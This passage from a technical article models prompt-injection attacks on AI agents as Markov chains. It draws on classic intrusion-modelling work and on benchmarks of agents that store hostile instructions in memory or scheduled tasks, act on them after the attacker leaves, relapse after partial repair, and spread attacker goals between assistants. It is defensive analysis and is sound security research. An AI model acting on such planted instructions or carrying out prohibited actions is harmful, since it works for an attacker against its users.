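| Detection in "injected" up by 0.1 | 27.8% | 4.03 |
| Detection in "persistent" up by 0.1 | 25.0% | 4.13 |
| Detection in "tool control" up by 0.1 | 28.6% | 4.71 |
| Half as many moves from "injected" to "persistent" | 23.8% | 4.88 |
| Half as many moves from "persistent" to "tool control" | 28.6% | 6.14 |
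| Half as many moves from "tool control" to "harm" | 25.0% | 5.25 |

Extra detection helps most in "persistent" because attacks stay there longest, which gives the scan more chances to work. In a chain that only moves forward, adding 0.1 to the detection probability in a state multiplies the chance of harm by $\ell/(\ell+0.1)$, where $\ell$ is the original chance of leaving that state in one step. The factors are 0.83 for "injected", 0.75 for "persistent" and 0.86 for "tool control". This ranking depends only on the three leaving probabilities, so it can be right even if the estimate of 1/3 is badly wrong.

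The second-last row shows that blocking is less effective when the attack can try again. Halving the chance that the assistant acts on a stored note cuts the probability of harm by less than 5 percentage points, because the note remains after each failure and, with only a 5% chance of detection per step, the attack usually gets several more tries. If the chance of detection in "persistent" were zero, halving the probability of that move would delay harm without making it any less likely. Blocking is more useful when combined with detection, since the delay gives the defender time to find the note.

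The ranking also depends on the routes in the model. Suppose an injected message leads directly to tool control as often as to a stored note, with probabilities of 0.5 for staying, 0.2 for each of these moves and 0.1 for detection. The chance of harm is now 48.9%. Raising the detection probability by 0.1 in a single state lowers it to 40.7% for "injected", 41.9% for "tool control" and 43.3% for "persistent". Scanning the notes goes from the best of the three defences to the worst, because many attacks now bypass the notes. An analyst who left out the direct route would therefore choose the wrong defence, even if they had estimated the other probabilities carefully.

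### The same model in continuous time

In continuous time, each move from state $i$ to state $j$ has a rate $\lambda_{ij}$ instead of a probability per step. The waiting time in state $i$ is exponential with mean $1/\sum_j\lambda_{ij}$, and the next state is $j$ with probability $\lambda_{ij}/\sum_k\lambda_{ik}$. Let $G$ be the matrix whose off-diagonal entries are the rates between transient states and whose diagonal entries are minus each state's total leaving rate. The matrix $-G^{-1}$ corresponds to $N$ in the discrete-time model, and its $(i,j)$ entry is the expected time spent in state $j$ when starting from state $i$. The sum of row $i$ is the mean time to absorption from state $i$. Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi's *Model-Based Evaluation* lists mean time to absorption among the standard measures for such chains.

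If we treat the probabilities of leaving the email assistant's states as daily rates, such as 0.3 a day from "injected" to "persistent", the chance of harm is again 1/3 and the mean time to absorption is 4.83 days. The timing of individual attacks differs, since harm can now happen at any moment after the start rather than only from the third step on. The waiting times are assumed to be exponential for convenience, and Nicol and colleagues call this assumption a major objection to such models.

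### From reliability to attacker effort

Security researchers took these models from reliability engineering, where engineers had long calculated the mean time until a machine fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether a security breach could be treated as a failure in such calculations. The ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", described the safeguards a developer had built into a system. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure how well the system would resist attack in use.

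They thought that time was usually the wrong scale for this. A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, however weak it is. Attackers can also prepare elsewhere, for example by practising on another copy of the system. A bribe takes almost no time, but a larger one is more likely to work. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed to measure the attacker's effort, which could include money, time, experience and ability. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security is the function

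$$R(e)=P(E>e),$$

the chance that it survives an attack of effort $e$. (This $R$ is unrelated to the exit matrix.) The mean of $E$ is the mean effort to breach. A system owner who wants the chance of a breach within a year would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year. Littlewood and colleagues kept this question separate because the answer depends on the attackers, while resistance to a given effort is closer to a property of the system.

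The paper contains no data, and it raises more questions than it answers. One is whether $R(e)$ falls to zero, meaning that enough effort always succeeds. In an absorbing chain, the answer depends on which absorbing states the modeller includes. In the email assistant's chain, two-thirds of attacks end in detection and so never lead to harm, however much time passes. If harm were the only absorbing state, every attack would eventually succeed, and the modeller could only calculate how much time or effort it would take.

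### The privilege graph

Researchers at LAAS, a public laboratory in Toulouse, applied the idea to Unix computers. They started from the privilege graph, which Dacier and Deswarte (1994) had introduced in *Privilege Graph* to analyse access rights. Each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user. An arrow from one node to another means that someone with the first set has a way to obtain the second, perhaps by guessing a password or planting a program that the other user will run.

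Some arrows represent ordinary features rather than flaws. A Unix user could list a colleague in a file called `.rhosts` to let the colleague use the account without its password. This may have been safer than sharing the password. But if the colleague had also listed a third person, that person could reach the first account without its owner's agreement. Checking each account separately would miss this.

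*Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) turned the graph into a Markov chain. It compared an intruder to someone in a maze with locked one-way doors, who can see into the next rooms but has no map. The intruder works on several locks at once, remembers the rooms already visited and never breaks a lock to reach a room that is already open. Each state of the chain is the whole set of privileges gained so far, and each lock gives way at its own constant rate. The aim was a measure that would rise with longer routes, fall with additional routes and depend mainly on the easiest route.

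A small worked example shows why looking for the most direct route is not enough. An ordinary user could attack account F directly, which took a week on average. The mean time to reach F in the full chain was only 0.31 weeks, chiefly because of a roundabout route through five other sets of privileges, each easy to obtain from the last. In another case, each route took more than four weeks on its own, but the intruder's mean time was about two weeks because several slow attacks were under way at once and any of them could succeed first.

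Dacier and colleagues also proposed testing changes in the model before making them on the real system. An administrator could delete an arrow, recalculate the mean time and use the result to persuade users to give up a convenient but dangerous setting. This is the same comparison as in the table of defences for the email assistant.

### Thirteen months of monitoring

The LAAS group then tried the method on a real network with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations, as described in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* by Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche. From June 1995 to the end of July 1996, their software scanned the network every day for 13 common types of vulnerability and built 385 privilege graphs. The abstract of the journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo,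 Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999), gives the monitoring period as nearly two years. The researchers left the vulnerabilities in place and did not ask users to change their habits, to see how the measures responded to ordinary changes.

The intruder in the model was any registered user, whom they called an insider. One goal was "root", the account with full control of a Unix system, and the other was the privileges of the system administrators' group. For each goal, the software calculated the mean effort to security failure, or METF. If $E_k$ is the mean effort spent in state $k$ and $P_{ki}$ is the chance that the next state is $i$, then

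$$\text{METF}_k=E_k+\sum_i P_{ki}\,\text{METF}_i.$$

In words, the effort still needed is the effort spent in the present state plus the average effort needed from the next one. METF is the mean time to absorption with effort in place of time, and a higher value means better security. This chain ends only when the intruder reaches the target, so it excludes the possibility that the intruder is detected or gives up.

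Each vulnerability had one of four success rates per unit of effort: 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. Ortalo and colleagues admit that their choice of level for each attack was "rather arbitrary". If all the rates were ten times too high, every METF would be ten times too low, but the percentage changes from one day to the next would stay the same. Errors in the ratios between levels are more serious, because they can change which vulnerability appears to matter most.

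### What the intruder still considers

Ortalo and colleagues calculated METF under two assumptions about the intruder. Under "total memory", the intruder at each stage considers every attack possible with any of the privileges gained so far, including attacks passed over earlier. Under "memoryless", the intruder considers only attacks that start from the most recently gained privileges, and so never goes back to try another route.

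"Memoryless" here describes which attacks the intruder still considers. The word more often describes a waiting time whose remaining length does not depend on how long one has already waited. Waiting times in the LAAS models are memoryless in that sense under both assumptions, because every attack has an exponential distribution of effort. Both models are also Markov chains, since the total-memory intruder's "memory" is part of the present state, which lists all the privileges gained so far.

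An example with invented vulnerabilities and rates from the LAAS scale shows how much the assumption matters. At first, the only route to the target goes through account C, and each of its two steps has a rate of 0.1, so the mean effort is $10+10=20$ under either assumption. Then a careless user opens a second route through account D, where the first step has a rate of 0.1 and the second has a rate of 0.01.

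The memoryless intruder needs an average effort of $1/(0.1+0.1)=5$ to get into C or D, and the two are equally likely to come first. From C the rest takes 10, and from D it takes 100. The mean effort is therefore

$$5+\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(100)=60.$$

By this measure, the new vulnerability makes the system three times as secure. The calculation is correct for an intruder who gets stuck at the hard second step in D and never tries C.

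The total-memory intruder also needs an effort of 5 for the first success, but can then keep working on both routes. If C comes first, the open attacks are the last step from C and the first step into D. They have equal rates, so the next success takes 5 on average and is equally likely to be either one. If it is D, the intruder has both accounts, and the two final steps have a combined rate of 0.11, which means a further effort of about 9.1. The same reasoning when D comes first gives the second half of the sum:

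$$5+\tfrac12\left(5+\tfrac12\times9.1\right)+\tfrac12\left(9.1+\tfrac{10}{11}\times9.1\right)\approx18.5.$$

Now the new vulnerability makes the target slightly easier to reach, as expected. Adding a route can never raise the mean effort under total memory, because the intruder loses nothing by having another option, but under the memoryless assumption it does so whenever the rest of the new route is harder than the whole of the old one.

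The total-memory model is harder to compute because it can have many more states. For a graph like this, the memoryless model has one state for each account, while the total-memory model has one for each combination of accounts, and 20 accounts can have about a million combinations. The LAAS software often could not finish the total-memory calculation, and it produced no result for the administrators' group for most of the experiment.

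### What the measures did

The two measures often moved together, but several ordinary user mistakes made them diverge. The table lists some of the events that Ortalo and colleagues investigated. A negative change in METF means the target became easier to reach.

| Date | Change in the system | Target | Change in number of routes | METF, total memory | METF, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
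| 24 August 1995 | One user's mistake gave nearly 600 others a means of attack | Administrators' group | +3,445 | Could not be calculated | +108% |
| 18 October 1995 | A user let everyone edit his `.rhosts` file | Root | +2 | −27% | −8% |
| 18 October 1995 | The same mistake | Administrators' group | +1 | −5% | +13% |
| 25 October 1995 | A user let his group edit some of his start-up files | Root | +46 | Could not be calculated | +74% |
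| 21 March 1996 | Several changes, including direct attacks on root open to everyone | Root | 0 | −98% | −98% |
| 30 May 1996 | Administrators closed most direct attacks on root | Root | −22 | +740% | +292% |

The October change to `.rhosts` is the clearest case. It made root easier to reach under both assumptions, but for the administrators' group the same mistake lowered the total-memory measure and raised the memoryless one, because it added a longer route that the memoryless intruder could lose time on. The August mistake was far more serious, but the memoryless measure more than doubled, and an administrator who looked only at that measure could think security had greatly improved.

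Ortalo and colleagues preferred the total-memory version when they could calculate it, because administrators could then focus on falls in the measure. With the memoryless version, they recommended investigating any large change in either direction. Simpler measures did worse. The length of the easiest route changed only three times during the experiment, once for root and twice for the administrators' group, so it missed most events. The number of routes changed constantly, often with almost no effect on METF, and on 21 March it stayed the same while METF for root fell by 98%.

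The group later built this kind of monitoring into a tool called ESOPE. Ortalo explains in *Implementation of a Distributed Security Monitoring Tool* that a significant change in the measure can trigger an alarm, and the software then uses the privilege graph to find the vulnerabilities responsible. Ortalo and Deswarte also applied the approach outside Unix, to a medium-size bank agency, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*.

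The experiment is good evidence that the method can run on a large system and pick a few important changes out of many small ones. It did not test whether the predicted efforts were right, because the researchers considered real attacks too rare to compare with the measures and used changes in the system instead. The total-memory measure fell whenever a new vulnerability appeared on its own, but this is unsurprising because the mathematics guarantees it for any set of rates. In their later slides, *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche describe the two assumptions as "2 extreme attacker behaviors" and ask what a real attacker would do. Nicol and colleagues expect most such models to be more useful for deciding how to improve a system than for stating exactly how secure it is.

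The same choice about the attacker's options arises with the email assistant. In the chain above, once the note is in the file, the attack can succeed only through that note, so the attacker resembles the memoryless intruder, who follows one route to its end. An outsider who sends new hostile messages while the first note is waiting is closer to the total-memory intruder. Including those messages would require new states, such as "note stored and hostile text in the current context", with their own probabilities of harm and detection.

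## The Markov property depends on how the states are defined

The chain for the email assistant predicts each move from the present state alone, and whether it can do so depends on what its states record. The term "memoryless" tends to obscure this because writers use it for three different assumptions. Each can fail while the other two hold. The LAAS group's "memoryless" intruder is a fourth usage. In the examples below, a hostile note is already in the assistant's file, so the attack is in the state "persistent".

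| Assumption | What it says | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property | Given the present state, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next one | The attack leaves "persistent" with a 30% chance at every request, but it is more likely to go to tool control if it has been there before |
| Time homogeneity | Transition probabilities stay the same as time passes | A software update on 1 June leaves the 30% unchanged but makes more of the exits end in detection |
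| Memoryless waiting time | The remaining wait does not depend on how long the attack has already waited | The assistant always acts on a note exactly ten requests after storing it |

With a fixed wait of ten requests, the Markov property in the last row holds only for the order in which the attack visits states. This is because a chain that takes one step per request with constant probabilities has geometrically distributed waiting times, not fixed ones. To predict what happens at the next request, we would also need to know how long the note has been there.

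### When merging states brings the past back

Suppose an attack has a 0.02 probability of taking control of a clean agent in the next step, and a 0.30 probability if the agent's memory is poisoned. A model with separate states for clean and poisoned agents can be Markov, because once we know the memory is poisoned, earlier events don't change the probability.

Now suppose that the monitoring system cannot see the memory and records both kinds of agent as "idle". If 10% of idle agents are poisoned, the average chance of compromise in the next step is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.30$, or 4.8%. Take two agents that are both idle now. One made a tool call for an attacker in the previous step, which a filter blocked, and the other did nothing unusual. If neither agent's memory has changed since, the chance that the first one is poisoned is

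$$\frac{0.1\times0.30}{0.048}=62.5\%,$$

and its chance of compromise in the next step is $0.625\times0.30+0.375\times0.02$, or 19.5%. The same calculation for the quiet agent gives a 7.4% chance that it is poisoned and a 4.1% chance of compromise. The two agents have the same label, but one is nearly five times as likely to be compromised next. Their histories matter because they are evidence about the memory, which the label leaves out.

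The condition for merging states safely is lumpability. As KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*, define it, a chain is lumpable if the merged process is still a Markov chain whatever the starting probabilities. This is true exactly when, for any two different groups $A$ and $B$ and any two states $u$ and $u'$ in $A$,

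$$\sum_{v\in B}P_{uv}=\sum_{v\in B}P_{u'v}.$$

In words, every state in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group. "Idle" fails this condition because its states have different probabilities, 0.02 and 0.30, of moving to the same group.

Two states can be merged if they have the same total probability of moving to each state in the merged model, even if the individual probabilities behind those totals differ. Suppose a hostile instruction can sit in an agent's memory file or in its list of scheduled tasks. From the memory file, the attack gains control of the mail tool with probability 0.20 and the browser with probability 0.10. From the task list, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.25. Both totals are 0.30, so if the two places are otherwise identical, and so are the two tools, an analyst can merge the places as long as the model also merges the tools. A model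 that keeps the tools separate must keep the places separate too, because the probabilities for each tool differ.

An analyst can still merge states that fail the condition and use an average, but the average is right only for a particular mix of those states. The 4.8% holds while 10% of idle agents are poisoned, and it becomes too low as that share rises. The approximate lumping method in Ward, Timár and Simon (2025), *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*, weights all the merged states equally. For "idle", equal weights would give 16% instead of 4.8%.

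KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out that the condition always holds if no states are merged or if all of them are. The first choice keeps all the information but saves no work, and the second leaves a model that can't predict anything of interest. A useful model merges only some states, and choosing them requires knowing which differences between states affect what happens next.

### What the state of an agent has to include

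For a chatbot that keeps nothing between sessions, closing the session ends the attack, as Narayan, Singh and Baskar (2026) note in *The Chronos Vulnerability*. An agent keeps more. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, write the input to an agent's language model at step $t$ as

$$I_t=[p_{\text{sys}},\,C_t,\,M_t,\,H_t,\,O_t],$$

where $p_{\text{sys}}$ is the developer's standing instructions, $C_t$ the conversation so far, $M_t$ the long-term memory, $H_t$ the list of scheduled tasks and $O_t$ the latest result from a tool. A new conversation clears $C_t$ but leaves $M_t$ and $H_t$ in place. Stored credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, also belong in the state of the whole system, even though the model may never read them.

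| Part of the state | Survives a new conversation? | What a model misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | No | The same request can get a different response after different earlier turns |
| Long-term memory | Yes | Agents that look identical can have very different chances of compromise |
| Scheduled tasks | Yes | The agent can act for the attacker when no user is present |
| Stored credentials | Yes | An attacker with a copy can return after the owner has wiped the agent |

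*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that conversation history can strongly affect whether an agent does something prohibited. In 20 scenarios, the researchers either asked an agent directly to take a prohibited action or gave it the transcript of an unfinished job in which another agent was about to take that action, and told it to continue. The tools, data and harmful goal were the same in both versions. Across four model set-ups, agents given the transcript carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of the scenarios, which was 5–45 percentage points more often than with the direct request. On ordinary tasks, the rate was 0–5%. Each set-up ran each scenario once, so the smallest difference, 5 points, is a single scenario and means little. But a state that recorded only the current goal could not account for the larger differences.

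### Attacks that continue after the attacker has left

Xu and colleagues built CarryoverBench to measure what happens when an attacker plants an instruction once and then does nothing more. It has 101 attack tasks in 12 everyday scenarios, such as banking, email and travel booking. In 35 tasks, the harm has to happen in the same session. In another 30, the instruction goes into the agent's list of scheduled tasks, which the agent carries out on a timer without a user. In the other 36, it goes into long-term memory, where it has an effect only when a later request leads the agent to act on it.

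The researchers scored planting and later action separately, using fixed rules rather than a language model as judge. After the planting session they ran five follow-up rounds, each with a fresh agent and an empty conversation but the same stored files. The results for the two delayed kinds of attack, converted to counts, were:

| Model | Scheduled tasks: planted (of 30) | Acted in round 1 | Acted in round 5 | Memory: planted (of 36) | Acted in round 1 | Acted in round 5 |
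|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

Most of the protection came from refusing to store the instruction. Once it was in the task list, agents acted on it in 55 of 62 cases in the first round. Xu and colleagues conclude that planted attacks do not measurably decay. This fits the memory attacks, where the total was 40 in round 1 and 41 in round 5. For scheduled tasks, the totals over the five rounds were 55, 54, 53, 52 and 50, which may be a slow decline, but five rounds are too few to tell.

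A single "planted" state with a constant chance of action per round does not fit the memory results for GLM-5. Four of its nine planted attacks worked in each of the five rounds, a rate of 44%. If every attack had a 44% chance in each round and the rounds were independent, we would expect between eight and nine attacks to work at least once. Only four ever did, so the same four worked every time and the other five never worked. An attack's result in the first round therefore predicted all its later results, which means that the "planted" state combined two kinds of attack.

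Based on the logs, the kind of address seems to have separated them. GLM-5 tended to hold back when a stored note told it to send something to an address that did not look internal, so a better Markov model would split the "planted" state by whether the address looks internal. The difference may be larger in the benchmark than in real use, because the benchmark made the models' sampling as predictable as possible and repeated the same request each round.

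Tests on a second agent program, Hermes, revealed another missing part of the state. Qwen3 stored the hostile note in 12 of the 36 memory tasks. It acted on 8 of the notes in the first round but only 3 in the second, although the notes were still there. The agent had found files from the first round and concluded that the job was already done. The state in a model of this system therefore needs to include those files as well as the note.

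The defences that Xu and colleagues tried mainly changed how often agents entered the planted state. General safety principles in the prompt cut GLM-5's rate of planting in the task list from 40% to 3%, but Qwen3's rate of planting in memory rose from 67% to 83%. Another defence told agents they could edit or delete suspicious entries in their own files, but none did in any of the five rounds. A model of these agents should therefore not assume that they return from "persistent" to "clean" without help.

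### What "restored to clean" has to mean

Under lumpability, a defender can put a repaired agent back in the "clean" state only if the agent has the same probability of every future move as an agent that the attacker never reached. This is a stricter test than whether the agent behaves normally today.

Xu and colleagues checked one partial repair. After planting, they restored all the files that had carried the attack to their original contents but left the agent's memory alone. They then gave separate copies of each agent different requests:

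| Next request | GLM-5: acted on the note | Qwen3-235B: acted on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the original request | 4 of 6 | 16 of 28 |
| Same request in other words | 5 of 6 | 15 of 28 |
| Different request in the same domain | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Unrelated request | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

Removing the source of the attack did not make the agents clean. A defender who tested them only with different or unrelated requests would have seen 68 harmless results in 68 tries and could have concluded that the repair was complete. A useful test gives a repaired agent and a fresh one the same requests, including some close to the request during which the attack arrived. Given these figures, CarryoverBench's main memory results are also an upper limit for ordinary use, where most requests would not match the planted note.

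Clearing the conversation or correcting the agent can also fail to end a compromise. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored instructions in agents' memories that made them choose the wrong tools. They cleared the conversation before each test, so any effect had to come from memory. With GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the wrong choices continued in every trial for more than 30 rounds, while agents with clean or harmless memories made none. The compromised agents relapsed even after the researchers explicitly corrected them, because the correction changed the conversation but left the stored instruction in place.

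For the email assistant, a full repair would cover the notes, the scheduled tasks, the inbox, any files the assistant created during the attack and any passwords the attacker could have copied. If the owner deletes the note but leaves the hostile email where the assistant will read it again, the assistant's memory is clean, but it is more likely to store a new note than before the attack.

### Inferring a state that the logs do not show

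Even with the right states, a defender usually cannot observe which one an agent is in. Logs record tool calls and messages, and an agent with a dormant hostile note can produce the same logs as a clean one. A hidden Markov model has two parts to deal with this: a Markov chain for the unseen states, and a table of how likely each observation is in each state. If $b_t(i)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $i$ at time $t$, given the log so far, then after a new observation $o$

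$$b_{t+1}(j)\propto P(o\mid j)\sum_i b_t(i)\,P_{ij}.$$

The sum predicts the next state from the transition probabilities, and the factor in front adjusts the prediction for the new observation. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Detection rates from *AgentShield* (2026) can illustrate the adjustment. AgentShield gives an agent fake tools and fake credentials that no legitimate task needs, so using one of them sets off an alarm. It raised alarms in 25.8–36.5% of attack attempts. From 485 tests of normal use, its makers put the false-alarm rate between 0 and 0.79%. Suppose that, before looking at the alarm, a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a session contained an attack. Take 30% as the alarm rate for attacks and 0.79% for normal use. If no alarm sounds, the chance of an attack becomes

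$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90\times0.9921}=7.3\%.$$

With an alarm, the estimate would be 81%. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of an attack, but the absence of an alarm hardly changes the estimate, because most attacks don't trigger one.

This calculation estimates whether the session contained an attack, not whether the attack succeeded. AgentShield's 25.8–36.5% is measured over all attempts, including those that the agent ignored. To infer compromise, the defender would need the alarm rate among successful attacks. If the hostile note is dormant, the agent has no reason to use the fake tools, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence about whether the note is there.

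*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) looks for evidence inside the language model instead, training simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect whether it has read injected instructions. (The "hidden states" in the title are these activations, not the states of a hidden Markov model.) The paper treats whether the model has read the instructions and whether it later obeys them as separate questions. In the email assistant's chain, such a classifier would help a defender identify the "injected" state, but the defender would still need transition probabilities to estimate what follows.

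The probabilities $b_t$ also solve the problem with the label "idle", which is not Markov on its own. If the hidden Markov model is correct, the label and the current probabilities together are Markov, because they summarise everything in the log that helps to predict the next step. The two idle agents from earlier had probabilities of 62.5% and 7.4% of being poisoned, and a defender who kept those numbers could discard the rest of their histories.

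### Too many states when agents interact

When one agent can compromise another, the number of states grows quickly with the number of agents. If five agents each have four possible states, there are $4^5=1{,}024$ joint states, and the table of transition probabilities has more than a million entries. With 20 agents, there are about a trillion joint states.

The usual remedy is to merge joint states and record only how many agents are in each individual state. For $N$ agents with $K$ states each, the number of possible counts is

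$$\binom{N+K-1}{K-1},$$

which is 56 for the five agents and 1,771 for twenty. This merging is exact if the agents are interchangeable. *Exact epidemic dynamics for generally clustered, complex networks* (2010) gives the case of a fully connected network, where counts are enough because every agent can reach every other.

The condition fails when position matters. In an example from Ward and colleagues, three agents are connected in a row and one is infected. It can infect two neighbours if it is in the middle but only one if it is at an end. Moving from one infected agent to two is therefore twice as likely in the first case, but a count of infected agents does not record this difference. Recording the middle agent separately gives six groups, only slightly fewer than the eight joint states. For real networks, *Reducing Spreading Processes on Networks to Markov Population Models* (2019)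 reports that exact symmetries of this kind are infeasible to find and would not shrink the model enough.

Epidemic models go further and treat all agents as if they mixed evenly, so that an infected agent is equally likely to reach any other. If $y$ is the share of agents infected, $\beta$ the rate at which one infected agent infects others when all of them are clean, and $\gamma$ the rate at which infected agents become clean again, then

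$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\beta y(1-y)-\gamma y.$$

One equation now replaces the whole table. Its key quantity is the reproduction number $\beta/\gamma$, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects while nearly all the others are clean. If $\beta$ is 0.3 a day and $\gamma$ is 0.1 a day, the reproduction number is 3, and the infection grows until two-thirds of agents are infected. The equation leaves out chance, however. In the random version of the model with the same rates, a single infected agent in a large population fails to start a lasting outbreak about one time in three.

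Wu and colleagues allow for different types of agent by defining a matrix $K$. Each entry is the average number of agents of one type that an infected agent of a given type infects, and the reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Suppose there are two types, and an infected agent of either type infects on average 0.2 agents of its own type and 0.9 of the other. With only one type, the infection would die out quickly, but with both, the reproduction number is 1.1 and the infection can spread. When the reproduction number is below 1, the expected total number of infections is the sum of the entries of $(I-K)^{-1}v$, where $v$ records the first infections. The same inverse gave the expected number of visits in the email assistant's chain, with steps in place of newly infected agents.

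If all agents are alike, Wu and colleagues' reproduction number is the number of agents that receive material from an infected one, multiplied by the chance that each adopts it. If the 40–95% from their transcript test is used as that chance, the reproduction number would reach the threshold of 1 at between 1.1 and 2.5 recipients. But they warn against estimating the reproduction number from such a test, because it did not measure whether agents passed anything on. They also did not observe an outbreak.

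They did find that operators may not know which agents can reach one another. In the default set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a public testing tool, two supposedly separate containers could exchange data over a shared network. If an operator leaves a contact out of the model, the forecast will be too low, however well the other parameters fit.

### What happened when attacks spread between agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to measuring an outbreak. It simulated offices and households in which each person has an assistant with private memory, and the assistants interact only through files their users exchange. Each run began with one hostile file. In 36 test settings with 3 to 12 assistants, the attacker's goal reached 38% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

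The paper also fits a simple chain to the length of the spread. If $S(h)$ is the chance of reaching at least $h$ assistants in succession, then

$$S(h)=S(1)\,p^{\,h-1},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the attack continues from one assistant to the next. After allowing for runs that ended too early, the estimates of $p$ were 0.71, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98, in the same order of models. A constant $p$ assumes that the tenth copy of the attack is as infectious as the first. This was plausible in the main tests because an outside service run by the attacker restored the text at each step. Without the service, the text degraded with every copy, so the number of copies made so far would have to be part of the state. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, whose attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and spread over up to five steps, also attribute most of the weakening to models garbling the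 text.

Larger simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files tested the mixing assumption more directly. Early in a run, each infected assistant infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The number of infections rose roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas an evenly mixed population with those numbers would show accelerating growth at first. The main limit on spread was how often clean assistants opened infected files. A clean assistant that opened one adopted the attacker's goal in 69–100% of cases, depending on the model.

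The averages also hid large differences in how many others each assistant infected. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no one, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The assistants that infected the most others were those with the most widely read files. An epidemic model that used only the average would not show that screening a few of these files could prevent much of the spread.

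The files also outlasted the infections in memory. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Resetting an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next infected file it reads can reinfect it. The epidemic equation uses $\gamma$ for how quickly assistants become clean but has no variable for infected files. Adding one would let the model predict reinfection even after every assistant had been reset.

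These numbers apply to attacks made after a long search for text that spreads. The search for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of its cost, and at that point about 20% of runs reached a second assistant. The simulated assistants could also send files to any outside address. Blocking unknown addresses would remove the service that kept the copies intact, and $p$ would then probably fall as the chain grew longer.

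## How long each stage takes

In a continuous-time Markov chain, the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution. This assumption can be wrong even when the states record everything relevant about an agent, and it affects the predicted probability that an attack will finish before a deadline or before someone notices it.

### Why memoryless waiting times are exponential

Let $T$ be the time an attacker needs to finish a stage, and let $S(t)=P(T>t)$ be the chance that the stage is still unfinished after $t$ hours. The waiting time is memoryless if the $s$ hours already spent make no difference to what remains:

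$$P(T>s+t\mid T>s)=P(T>t).$$

By the definition of conditional probability, the left side is $S(s+t)/S(s)$, so

$$S(s+t)=S(s)\,S(t).$$

If the one-hour value is $a$, then $S(2)=a^2$ and $S(3)=a^3$, and $S(\tfrac12)=\sqrt a$ because two half-hours must multiply to $a$. The same argument gives $S(t)=a^t$ for every rational $t$. Since $S$ can never rise, the times in between must follow the same curve. Apart from the trivial cases in which the attacker finishes at once or never, the only solution is $S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda=-\ln a$. This is the exponential distribution, with mean $1/\lambda$ and constant hazard $\lambda$. If time passes in steps, the same reasoning leads to the geometric distribution. *Analysis of sojourn time distributions for semi-Markov models* (2022) notes both results for the time that a Markov process spends in a state.

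If a stage's duration is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 hours, an attacker who has already worked on it for ten hours can expect to need another 12, the same as one who has just begun. This assumption roughly fits an attacker who guesses passwords at random without keeping track of the failures. It does not fit copying a large file or working through a list of known flaws, because each hour of work leaves less to do.

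An exponential distribution also produces many very short times. If the mean is 12 hours, half of all attempts finish within 8.3 hours and 15% finish within 2 hours.

*Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) uses exponential times for the steps of an attack tree and points out another consequence of doing so, which is that an attacker with enough time always succeeds. The same is true of any distribution that gives every attack a finite finishing time. To represent a step that some attackers can never complete, a model needs a separate probability that the step never happens.

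### The race between attack and detection

Suppose an attack takes 12 hours on average and a monitoring system detects attacks at a constant rate, also after 12 hours on average. The attacker wins if the attack finishes first. An attack that takes exactly $t$ hours escapes detection with probability $e^{-t/12}$, so the attacker's overall chance is the average of this quantity over all possible attack times:

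$$P(\text{attacker wins})=E\left[e^{-T/12}\right].$$

If the attack is one exponential stage with a mean of 12 hours, equal to the mean time to detection, the attacker has a 0.50 chance of finishing undetected. If it consists of three exponential stages with means of 4 hours each, the attacker has a $12/(12+4)$, or 0.75, chance of completing each stage undetected once it begins, because detection is memoryless. The chance of completing all three is $0.75^3$, or 0.42. If the attack always takes exactly 12 hours, the chance is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

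The table adds a fourth case in which most attacks are quick and a few are very slow. All four cases have a mean of 12 hours.

| Attack time | Finished within 2 hours | Finished within 24 hours | Average time left if unfinished after 10 hours | Attacker beats detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential stage | 15% | 86% | 12 hours | 50% |
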